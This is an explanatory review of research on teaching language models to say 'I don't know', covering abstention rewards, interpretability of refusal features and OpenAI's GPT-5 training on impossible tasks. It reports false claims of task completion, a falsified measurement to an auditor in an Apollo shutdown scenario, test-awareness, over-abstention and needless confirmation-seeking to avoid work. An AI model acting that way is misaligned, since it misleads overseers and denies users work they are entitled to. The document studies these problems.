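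The new reward can make abstaining worthwhile even though it doesn't penalize wrong answers. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem is one of the unanswerable 10%, and would have a chance p of solving it if it were answerable. Answering scores 0.9 × p on average and "I don't know" scores 0.1, so abstaining is better when p is below about 11%. Ordinary training has no unanswerable problems, so abstaining is never better. The share of unanswerable problems therefore implicitly sets how cautious the model is trained to be. If half the problems were unanswerable, a model that couldn't tell which ones would score at least as well by always abstaining.

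All the factual questions were unanswerable, as in the *R-Tuning* test (one asked where all aliens are located), so a model could score 100% by always declining. The result therefore does not show that the training, which contained only mathematics, transferred well to factual questions. The answerable tests covered only mathematical and scientific problems, so they would not have revealed whether a model declined every factual question. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and judged about 87% to be correct, so some of the "unanswerable" training problems probably had answers.

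Reasoning training doesn't always make models guess more. OpenAI found that o1-mini and o1-preview, its first reasoning models, left more SimpleQA questions unattempted than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did. Models in the mathematics experiments probably abstained less because of the reward and the choice of problems, not because they learned to reason.

### Comparing answers within a group

Several newer methods give abstention its own value in the reward. *TruthRL* and a method by An and Xu both build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates a group of responses to the same question. It then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

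*TruthRL* (2025) compares two rewards. The binary reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The ternary reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a group of four responses contains one right answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers. With the binary reward, the average is −0.5, and "I don't know" scores half a point below it, the same as the wrong answers. With the ternary reward, the average is −0.25, so "I don't know" scores a quarter of a point above it and becomes more likely.

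If the other three answers are all right, the average reward rises to 0.75 and "I don't know" becomes less likely. Comparing answers within the group therefore makes the pressure to abstain on each question depend on how well the model is currently answering it. With these rewards, abstaining scores higher than the model's average answer when fewer than half of its answers are right. *TruthRL* reports that during training the ternary reward raised abstention on one set of questions and lowered it on another, so it did not simply make "I don't know" more common everywhere.

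*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) rewards a model for correctly labelling each of its answers "sure" or "unsure", with "unsure" counting as an abstention. The model answers a question ten times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. Answers in a group of five or more earn a point if labelled "sure", and answers in smaller groups earn a point if labelled "unsure". For example, if six answers say Osaka and the other four name different cities, the six should be labelled "sure" and the four "unsure". This holds even if Osaka is wrong, because agreement measures consistency, not truth. A separate reward for correct answers is meant to reduce this problem.

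An and Xu trained two open models on ParaRel and tested them on three further datasets. They compared the results with those of *R-Tuning*, a supervised method. They scored each model out of 100, giving credit both for answering the questions it knew before training and for abstaining on the rest.

| Test questions | Llama 3 8B: *R-Tuning* | Llama 3 8B: new method | Qwen2.5 7B: *R-Tuning* | Qwen2.5 7B: new method |
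|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, used in training | 79.0 | 74.3 | 82.7 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA | 49.5 | 70.8 | 54.4 | 81.1 |
| Natural Questions | 43.5 | 61.3 | 38.7 | 66.8 |
| SciQ, science exam questions | 39.5 | 62.3 | 48.3 | 64.6 |

*R-Tuning* did better on the collection used in training but much worse on the others, mostly because it abstained too often. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 answered 68.4% of questions correctly before training, 26.3% after *R-Tuning* and 61.7% after the new method.

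These comparisons change both the training algorithm and the signal for when to abstain. An and Xu also ran one that comes closer to isolating the algorithm. They used the same training data, sorted by how much the model's answers differed in meaning, once for supervised finetuning and once for reinforcement learning. On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning raised Llama 3's score from 47.7 to 65.0 and Qwen2.5's from 45.4 to 72.0. This suggests that learning from its own scored attempts helps a model apply abstention to new collections of questions, though all the questions were short factual ones.

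When An and Xu removed the reward for right answers, the model abstained on almost everything. It could get the full confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and labelling each one "unsure". Moon mentions similar work by Che and colleagues (2026), in which models trained by reinforcement learning with an option to abstain could end up always abstaining. This is hard to undo in GRPO because if every response in a group is "I don't know", they all get the same score, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that question.

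Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) propose another method, reinforced hesitation. According to Moon, models trained for one particular penalty for wrong answers did better at high penalties than an external rule for withholding doubtful answers, but a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly. This is a problem for a developer who wants one model for both low-stakes and high-stakes uses.

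### Stating the score in the prompt

An open rubric is useful only if the model follows it. Moon's November 2026 test used Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of small open models. The instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" affected abstention far more than the confidence threshold did.

Without that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the models' average abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points, although a higher threshold should lead to more abstention. A model acting on a fixed estimate of its chance of being right would, if it abstained at one threshold, also abstain at every higher one. On average, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of the questions, and one did so on 40%.

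The wording of the instruction affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, stating the rule as points won and lost led to 24% abstention, while two paraphrases led to 35% and 10%. Asking the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, with no threshold, led to 55%. A high rate of abstention under a stated rule therefore doesn't prove that the model follows the rule.

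With the rule stated at 75%, all 12 versions scored below a model that always abstains. One larger model, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, scored above that baseline. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough, so the ability to follow a stated rule may come with scale. Moon's results don't settle this, because they include no model above 32 billion parameters.

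Moon finetuned OLMo 3 7B on trivia questions to answer when the estimated chance of being right was above a stated threshold, and to say "I don't know" otherwise. Training used thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. When Moon trained with four thresholds instead of two, the share of questions answered fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions of the model answer about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold. Moon used supervised finetuning, but cites work by Jiayun Wu and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning with a stated threshold also left models insensitive to it.

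Moon also tested having a program decide when to abstain. The model answered every question, then judged in a separate conversation whether its answer was correct. The program converted that judgement into a probability, using questions with known answers, and withheld the answer if the probability was below the threshold. Averaged over the 12 versions, this system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The program applies the threshold by design, but the system works only if the probabilities are accurate. When Moon set up the conversion on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

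## Claude 3.5 Haiku: a learned default of not answering

The training experiments compared models' answers before and after a change, so they don't show what the training altered inside the models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of the internal process that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small, fast model that the American company Anthropic released in October 2024. They found that when the model acts as an assistant, it declines to answer by default, and that this default switches off when there are signs that the model knows the person or topic.

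### Features and interventions

A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that appear when the text involves something recognizable, such as Texas, a rhyme or an apology. Each feature has a strength, which is zero on most text. People label a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest and judging what they have in common.

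Lindsey and colleagues looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate part of it. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature strengthened or weakened the others and the next word, then kept only the most important links. The resulting diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model.

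Lindsey and colleagues tested such hypotheses with interventions, in which they forced a feature to a chosen strength while the real model processed a prompt, then checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When they turned down the Texas features and turned up the California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

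### A famous name and an invented one

The researchers gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, not formatted as a conversation, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they had the model act as an assistant and asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

In the second case, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but another group of features, which Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer", pushes it more strongly towards an apology. The "can't answer" features also appear in other conversations where the assistant questions a premise or says it has too little information.

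The features that push the model towards declining receive input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a person and an assistant, so the push is there before anything in the question suggests that the model doesn't know the answer. A group of "unfamiliar name" features adds to the push, and these also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan starts with the same default toward not answering. But his name activates features specific to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

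Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant format gives declining a strength of 5 and the word "sport" gives naming a sport a strength of 4. For Batkin, the model declines, because 5 is greater than 4. If recognizing Jordan takes 6 away from declining, its strength drops to −1 and the model names a sport. If a half-familiar name took away only 2, declining would drop to 3 and the model would still name a sport, although it might know nothing about that person's sport.

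The interventions mostly supported the diagram. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named sports apparently at random, including chess. When they turned those features down in the Jordan question, which asked for a one-word answer, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The features for the assistant format act like the bias terms in image classifiers. They are active for every question, and nothing opposes them if the model recognizes nothing in the question. Lindsey and colleagues did not examine how training produced this default.

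### Misfires in both directions

The suppressing features respond to familiar names, even when the model doesn't know the fact in question. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, the model said it could not confidently name one.

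Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. For Batson, none of the "known answer" features were active, and turning them on made the model invent a paper. So the model probably gave a false answer about Karpathy because its default of not answering was switched off by mistake.

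This kind of error should be most common for subjects that appear in a model's training data but that the model has learned little about, which fits the *HalluHard* results on obscure real works.

The default can also apply when the model can answer correctly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asking for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, or when told it was a graduate student, it correctly simplified the root to 3√3. In the diagram, features for role-playing a child and a feature for problems that cannot easily be solved strengthened the "I don't know" response. When the "preschool student" was asked for the square root of 25, the feature for difficult problems was inactive and the model answered.

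An active "I don't know" signal therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. A developer who used it to detect ignorance would also flag cases where the model was told to play an ignorant character. This example comes from a single diagram, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

The main study also rests on few examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand one diagram, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Nobody has counted how many of the model's false answers come from misfires like the one about Karpathy.

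Some interventions also failed. Turning up the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. In general, features had to be turned up far beyond their normal strengths to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

### What finetuning contributed

The pickleball answer suggests that pretraining left the model with a tendency to guess, and Lindsey and colleagues attribute the apology to finetuning. The features that turn on "can't answer" respond to the conversation format, which fits that explanation. But finetuning could have either created the ability to recognize unfamiliar names or connected an existing ability to a new response.

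In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found evidence for the second possibility in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with base and chat versions. They asked the base model to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped everything in between.

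They then searched a collection of features from the base model for those active on one group and not the other. The best ones separated the groups for all four kinds of item. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat model, which Google had finetuned to decline some questions for lack of knowledge. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's pattern to the model's internal numbers. When they added the "unknown" feature, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items. When they added the "known" feature, it declined slightly fewer than usual and described a basketball player who doesn't exist. It declined far less often when they changed its weights so that no part of it could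 produce the "unknown" pattern.

Since these features came from the base model, Ferrando and colleagues concluded that finetuning had probably repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, finetuning on examples relabelled "I don't know" could link that response to a distinction the model already makes. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, retrieve facts about a named item. They give more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature lowered that weight even for known names, so a model steered this way may decline partly because less information about the name reaches the point where the answer begins.

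Finetuning also added new features, besides reconnecting existing ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the same two versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a tool that learns one set of features for both models and shows which matter in only one. The standard crosscoder made many features look new even though the base model also had them. After correcting this, they still found features specific to the chat model, including one for false information and several for different reasons to refuse.

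Training after pretraining may even determine which response is the default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, 784 factual questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and declined 147. All 147 were about the period after its training data ended, and most of its replies to them began by mentioning its knowledge cutoff. It declined none of the obscure older questions, although it got about two thirds of them wrong.

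Kazei searched 32,768 features of Qwen and found several that marked declining, but none that marked making something up. He concluded that Qwen attempts an answer by default, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. Llama 3.2 3B looked more like Claude. It declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not get right, compared with 37% for Qwen.

A difference in training could explain this. Llama 3's developers added a training stage that taught it to decline questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no such stage in the report on Qwen3. He says the same of Gemma, but Ferrando and colleagues quote a passage from Gemma 2's report that says its finetuning data included examples that encourage the model to refuse, in order to reduce hallucinations. The comparison covers only a few small models that also differ in many other ways, so it supports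 the explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Whether models use the features that steer them

Steering shows that a feature can change how often a model abstains, but not that the model relies on the feature when nobody interferes. Ferrando and colleagues added a pattern about twice as large as the whole activation vector it was added to, and a change that large might affect the output through routes that ordinary text never uses.

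Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the same Gemma features. They first reproduced the original effect. On 400 questions about unknown items, steering with the "unknown" feature raised abstention from 33% to 79%. They then changed the feature only at the last part of the item's name. Setting it to a high value that it reaches on ordinary text raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the far higher value that the original steering produced raised abstention by 12 points.

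In another test, Che and Li matched 148 questions about unknown items with similar questions about known ones. The model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown items. If the "unknown" feature caused this gap, copying its value from a question about an unknown item into the matching question about a known one should reproduce most of the gap. Copying it reproduced 12% of the gap, or about 3.4 points. Copying the "known" feature reproduced 5%, or about 1.4 points. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

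The test can detect a real effect. Che and Li ran a similar check on an internal pattern for refusing instructions. When they set the pattern to a value typical of refusals, refusals rose by 29 points.

They also tried broader patterns, each the average difference between the model's internal numbers on known and unknown items. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this pattern from unknown items reproduced 89% of the gap in abstention between known and unknown items. Replacing it with the value for known items removed only 7% of the gap, and other parts of the model may have compensated by carrying the same information. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% of the gap and replacing removed 61%. A model's internal signs of familiarity seem to affect whether it abstains, but the single features that Ferrando and colleagues published account for little of that effect.

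Che and Li did not test Claude. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on groups of features rather than single ones, and they had a diagram of the links between them, which is more evidence than steering alone provides. But they needed unusually strong interventions, which raises the same doubt. There is good evidence that the model has "can't answer" features and that these can change its answer, but it is still uncertain how much of its everyday abstaining depends on them.

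The pattern that best detects an unknown name may not be the one that makes a model decline. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about made-up things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From the fifth of the model's 26 layers onwards, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the two groups using the model's internal numbers. Yet when the researchers added the average difference between the groups to those numbers, the model made up more answers. A second pattern, built from the opening words of cautious and confident replies, cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

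Galeone and colleagues measured nearly the same angle between a detecting pattern and a refusing pattern before and after finetuning, and concluded that pretraining creates the gap between them. However, they read both patterns from the weights that turn internal numbers into words, so the similar angles may show only that finetuning hardly changed those weights. Their result still fits the Karpathy example, in which a model's handling of a name did not match its decision about whether to decline.

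Steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests could have the side effect of making it guess more. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Qwen3-4B was at first unsure who had played a film character who doesn't exist. After the pattern for refusing harmful requests was subtracted, it named a made-up actress.

Even a successful push towards declining may change only the first few words of a response. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B towards declining on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. At a strength just below the size of the model's own internal numbers, 97% of its responses opened with words typical of declining, but only 30% went on to decline. The rest gave an answer after an opening such as "As of 2024", which can begin either an answer or an abstention. Forcing the model to begin with words like these had about the same effect.

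### Ten open models that lean towards answering

The Claude study explains a few answers in detail. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a general pattern in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three collections. Some of the questions are unanswerable, either because they have no definite answer (one collection) or because the answer is missing from the accompanying text (the other two).

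They measured each model's leaning just before it produced its first token. At that point, a model has a score for every possible token. The researchers listed the tokens that begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and counted all others as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token).

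If the margin Δ is zero or more, it favours answering, and if it is negative, it favours abstaining. In one example, a Qwen model had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question. Because the scores are logarithmic, its most probable answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as its most probable abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

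The margin was usually lower on unanswerable questions, so it partly reflects whether an answer exists. But on average the models preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the larger Qwen model to 41% for the smaller Gemma. They also preferred to abstain on 32% of the answerable ones.

Each component of a transformer adds to a running total, so the margin is roughly the sum of the components' contributions. To find where the preference comes from, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates toward open in one run and toward closed in another. Most gates moved as they were pushed. The components whose gates resisted form what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's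 components.

Components that favour answering are mostly in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining come later. Support for answering builds over about the first 80% of the network, even on questions where the model ends up abstaining. On those questions, later components then push sharply towards abstaining. On the unanswerable questions that the model answers, support for answering builds until about 90% of the way through, and the later correction is too small to make the model abstain.

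Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, declined by default, and recognition had to overcome that default. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different models and different kinds of question, and Kazei's comparison suggests that models can differ in their default. Nguyen and colleagues also tracked the total across layers, while Lindsey and colleagues traced links between features, so "default" and "early" don't describe the same thing.

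Strengthening the late components helped only partly. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied these components' output by up to three, the models answered about a third fewer unanswerable questions, but needless abstention rose from 32% to 41.5%. The models still answered some unanswerable questions even with the output multiplied by 1,000.

The labels for the two groups are also rough. Removing the early components made far more responses switch from abstaining to answering than the reverse, and it made the margin worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. If these components only promoted answering, removing them should have made the models abstain more. They evidently also carry information about whether a question has an answer.

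Without changing the models, the researchers then trained a small separate network to determine from the contributions of the circuit's components whether the model should answer. The models' own margins led to the right choice on 69.2% of questions, and the added network raised this to 81.4%. Needless abstention fell from 32% to 12.7%. A model's internal values thus contain information about when to abstain that its first word doesn't fully reflect.

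The gain probably didn't come just from training the added network on questions labelled answerable or unanswerable. The same kind of network, trained on as many components from outside the circuit, was right only 69.4% of the time. But a rival method that reads a model's full internal state, without locating any circuit, averaged 79.2%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on having found the right 5% of components.

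The gain was smaller, at 6.9 points, on two collections that the added network had not seen in training, but every model improved. All these tests used questions that cannot be answered from the information available. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as the request for a paper by Karpathy.

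## GPT-5: training a model to admit that a task cannot be done

Most of the training experiments so far used small models and short questions. OpenAI applied the same idea to GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, and extended it to whole tasks. During training, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the release, compares GPT-5 with o3, the company's previous leading reasoning model. "GPT-5" here means the version that reasons before it answers.

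OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit when it can't do a task because o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions it hadn't taken or finished tasks it hadn't finished. For example, a model that can't run a program might report that the program passed all its tests. OpenAI calls this deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. A mistake doesn't count as deception if the model's reasoning led to it.

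Reinforcement learning can teach a model to claim success falsely when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a solution that the grader accepts earns 1 point, anything else earns 0, and the grader wrongly accepts one false claim of success in ten. On an impossible task, a false claim earns 0.1 points on average and an honest admission earns 0, so training favours the false claim. Giving 1 point for an admission on such tasks makes training favour honesty instead. Grading is also easier when the developer has made the task impossible, because every claim to have completed it is false.

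### Three kinds of impossible task

OpenAI chose settings in which its earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive. In the coding tasks, the model worked as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a command line. Each task contained an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, such as a missing network connection, missing hardware, or a workload far too large to finish.

Other tasks required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had switched off or set to return error codes. When a tool failed to supply information, earlier models had made it up. In the remaining tasks, OpenAI removed something important from the user's request. For example, a user might ask about an image without attaching it, and earlier models would describe the missing image anyway.

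OpenAI didn't have to test what the model knew first, as a developer who relabels trivia questions does, because a task that depends on a missing image is impossible for any model. But the training still had to teach GPT-5 to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. The share of impossible tasks in training could affect how readily the model gives up, as in the mathematics experiments by Shi and colleagues, but OpenAI doesn't report that share.

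### The results against o3

The first three rows of the table show how often each model gave a deceptive response. The fourth shows recall on AbstentionBench, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, so higher is better. To make the four rows roughly comparable, the last column shows how much failures fell, counting each missed abstention as a failure.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | Relative fall in failures |
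|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with an obstacle, deception rate | 0.47 | 0.17 | 64% |
| Browsing with broken tools, deception rate | 0.61 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Questions about missing images, deception rate | 0.87 | 0.09 | 90% |
| AbstentionBench, recall | 0.44 | 0.53 | 16% |

The gains were largest where the test resembled the training. OpenAI made the missing-image test by removing every chart from CharXiv, a collection of questions about charts, and this is almost exactly the example OpenAI gives of a training task. On AbstentionBench, which outside researchers wrote, GPT-5 still failed to abstain on 47% of the unanswerable questions.

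In the coding test, GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of the 11 types of obstacle, so the improvement didn't come from one easy type. The result would be stronger evidence of transfer if OpenAI had kept some types out of training and reported them separately.

OpenAI also checked conversations representative of real use. A second model, used as a monitor, read the reasoning that GPT-5 and o3 wrote before answering. It flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's. On a set of labelled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it flagged 84% of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags could be lower in real use, where deception is rarer than in the labelled set. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses, nearly half of GPT-5's flags would be false.

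### Other explanations for the gains

OpenAI compared two finished models, not two versions of GPT-5 trained with and without the impossible tasks. GPT-5 was also newer and more capable than the other model, and other parts of its training differed. Greater ability might help a model notice that a chart is missing, even though it can't help the model see the chart.

Some of the difference between the tests may also come from how easy the problems are to notice. A browser that returns an error code gives the model a clear sign of trouble, while a question with a false premise may look normal. GPT-5 could have learned a general habit of admitting problems and still do worse on AbstentionBench because it misses them more often there.

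The measures also differ. If a model overlooks a false premise and answers confidently, its response matches its reasoning, so the response may not count as deceptive, but it would still lower the model's recall. None of the four results measures how often GPT-5 gave up on a task it could have done.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 without web access answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, and abstained on about 5%. The older o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% wrongly, so it hardly ever abstained. GPT-5 still guessed on almost nine in ten of the questions it didn't get right. Training it to report a broken browser evidently did little to stop it from guessing on factual questions. The smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the same questions, so OpenAI could train a model to abstain much more often than GPT-5 did.

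Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, ran its own tests before the release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports how often models concealed or misrepresented something, averaged over 24 test environments. The rate was 5.12% for o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5. It was 28.36% for a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which OpenAI makes for testing by changing the training after pretraining. This suggests that later training accounts for much of GPT-5's honesty, but the two versions' training may differ in more than the use of impossible tasks.

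GPT-5 was less honest than o3 in one of Apollo Research's environments. The model had to take a measurement and report it to an auditor, knowing that the true value could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, and o3 in 0%. When the prompt said that nothing mattered except the model's goal, the rates were 21% and 1%. In one run, GPT-5 invented a backup refrigerator and reported its temperature. The model could have reported honestly in this environment, so the training on impossible tasks did not directly apply.

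GPT-5 may also behave better when it suspects a test. In 48% of Apollo Research's samples, its reasoning mentioned how someone would grade the task, and in 14% it identified the task as a test of honesty or ethics. Apollo Research first thought that this awareness was associated with less deception, but with better graders it found no consistent link within individual environments. This weakens the concern but doesn't rule it out, because the analysis covers only suspicions that the model wrote down.

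### GPT-5.2 and the missing images

The improvement on missing images didn't last. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from several of the same tests on that model and its predecessor, GPT-5.1. The table shows the share of responses that counted as deceptive.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
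| Missing image, flexible output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The 9% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5 on missing images isn't directly comparable with these figures, because the December test counted whether the model attempted an answer and split the questions by output format. But the measure was the same for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the failure rate under strict formats more than doubled from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

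Some of the questions came with instructions such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows this literally can't mention that the image is missing. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction. The prompt in Moon's experiments also limited replies, but it allowed the model to reply "I abstain" instead of answering.

The format explains only part of the change. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 became 20 percentage points worse even when the format was flexible. Something in GPT-5.2's training had made it less likely to admit that an image was missing, though it was about as likely as before to admit that its browsing tools were broken. GPT-5 had been given the same kind of training for both behaviors, so a developer can't assume that a later model will keep both or lose both.

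Some of the coding failures occurred when the task didn't match the program GPT-5.2 had received. In these cases the model tended to write the missing program from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt instead of falsely claiming success. But someone who asks for a repair to an existing program would still want to know that the program is missing.

In ordinary traffic, the rate of deception fell sharply over the same period. This is consistent with the other results, because few users forget to attach an image and also require the answer to be a single integer. But a developer who tracked only the average could miss the loss of a fallback that matters in rare cases.

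### Why GPT-5.4's tests count unnecessary questions

A model can also avoid false claims by asking for permission instead of doing the work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) added "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" to the company's checks for deception. OpenAI says it added this check because its earlier research had found the behaviour in GPT-5.1 and classed it as deceptive.

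OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) helps explain this classification. It describes a test for "unnecessary confirmation-seeking as task avoidance", which means asking for permission when the task is ready to carry out and no rule or ambiguity requires a question. For example, a model asked to change a document's title to "Final report" might reply, "Would you like me to change the title?" The question gives the false impression that the model needs something more from the user.

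Counting unnecessary questions matters for judging honesty about impossible tasks. A model that stops to ask hasn't claimed to finish anything, so it could lower its rate of false claims just by starting less work. This resembles over-abstention on factual questions, where a model avoids errors by declining questions it could have answered. OpenAI does not attribute GPT-5.1's unnecessary questions to the training on impossible tasks, but rewarding a model for admitting that it can't do a task could plausibly encourage them.

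To measure the behaviour, OpenAI took conversations representative of how people used GPT-5.2, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each. A program then labelled the replies. OpenAI uses the results mainly to look for large changes for the worse, because the recreated conversations don't perfectly match real use.

A model can also ask too few questions. On a collection of health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for much less background information than GPT-5.2. It did better when the user had already supplied enough, but worse at asking when something might be missing. Its overall score on the criteria that physicians had agreed on still rose, from 94.5% to 96.6%. OpenAI doesn't say why the model asked less. A higher overall score can therefore hide a weaker fallback, as with the ordinary traffic in December.

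GPT-5.4 also gave developers more control over when the model asks for confirmation while operating a computer. OpenAI had previously trained a single policy for this into its models. It trained GPT-5.4 to follow whatever policy its instructions contain, so developers could change the policy without retraining the model.

### False claims of completion after GPT-5.4

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that a near-final version of the model falsely claimed to have completed Apollo Research's Impossible Coding Task in 29% of samples. The rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive on Apollo Research's other tests for such concealment, so the increase occurred in exactly the kind of situation that GPT-5's training had targeted.

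A deception rate depends heavily on what counts as deception. When Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition for an environment of the same name, GPT-5's rate fell from 57% to 2.1%. Neither figure can therefore be compared with GPT-5.5's 29% to show a trend. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 is safer because both rates come from the same evaluation.

OpenAI doesn't explain the increase. It describes GPT-5.5 as asking for less guidance and continuing until a task is done. Training for persistence might weaken the habit of admitting failure. In OpenAI's own test on recreated coding sessions, GPT-5.5 also more often acted as though it had done work that already existed, though nearly all the problems in that test were minor. In recreated ChatGPT conversations, some kinds of deception became more common and others less common.

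The next release, GPT-5.6, came in July 2026. OpenAI had Sol, the leading version of GPT-5.6, write new final replies to recent ChatGPT conversations and compared them with new replies from GPT-5.5. Sol misrepresented whether it had completed work about 30% less often. This improvement is uncertain because the method's estimates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from the rates in actual use by a factor of 1.5, which is larger than the improvement. Some of this error should cancel out because both models' replies were produced the same way. OpenAI also tested many kinds of behaviour without adjusting for the chance that some would appear to change by luck.

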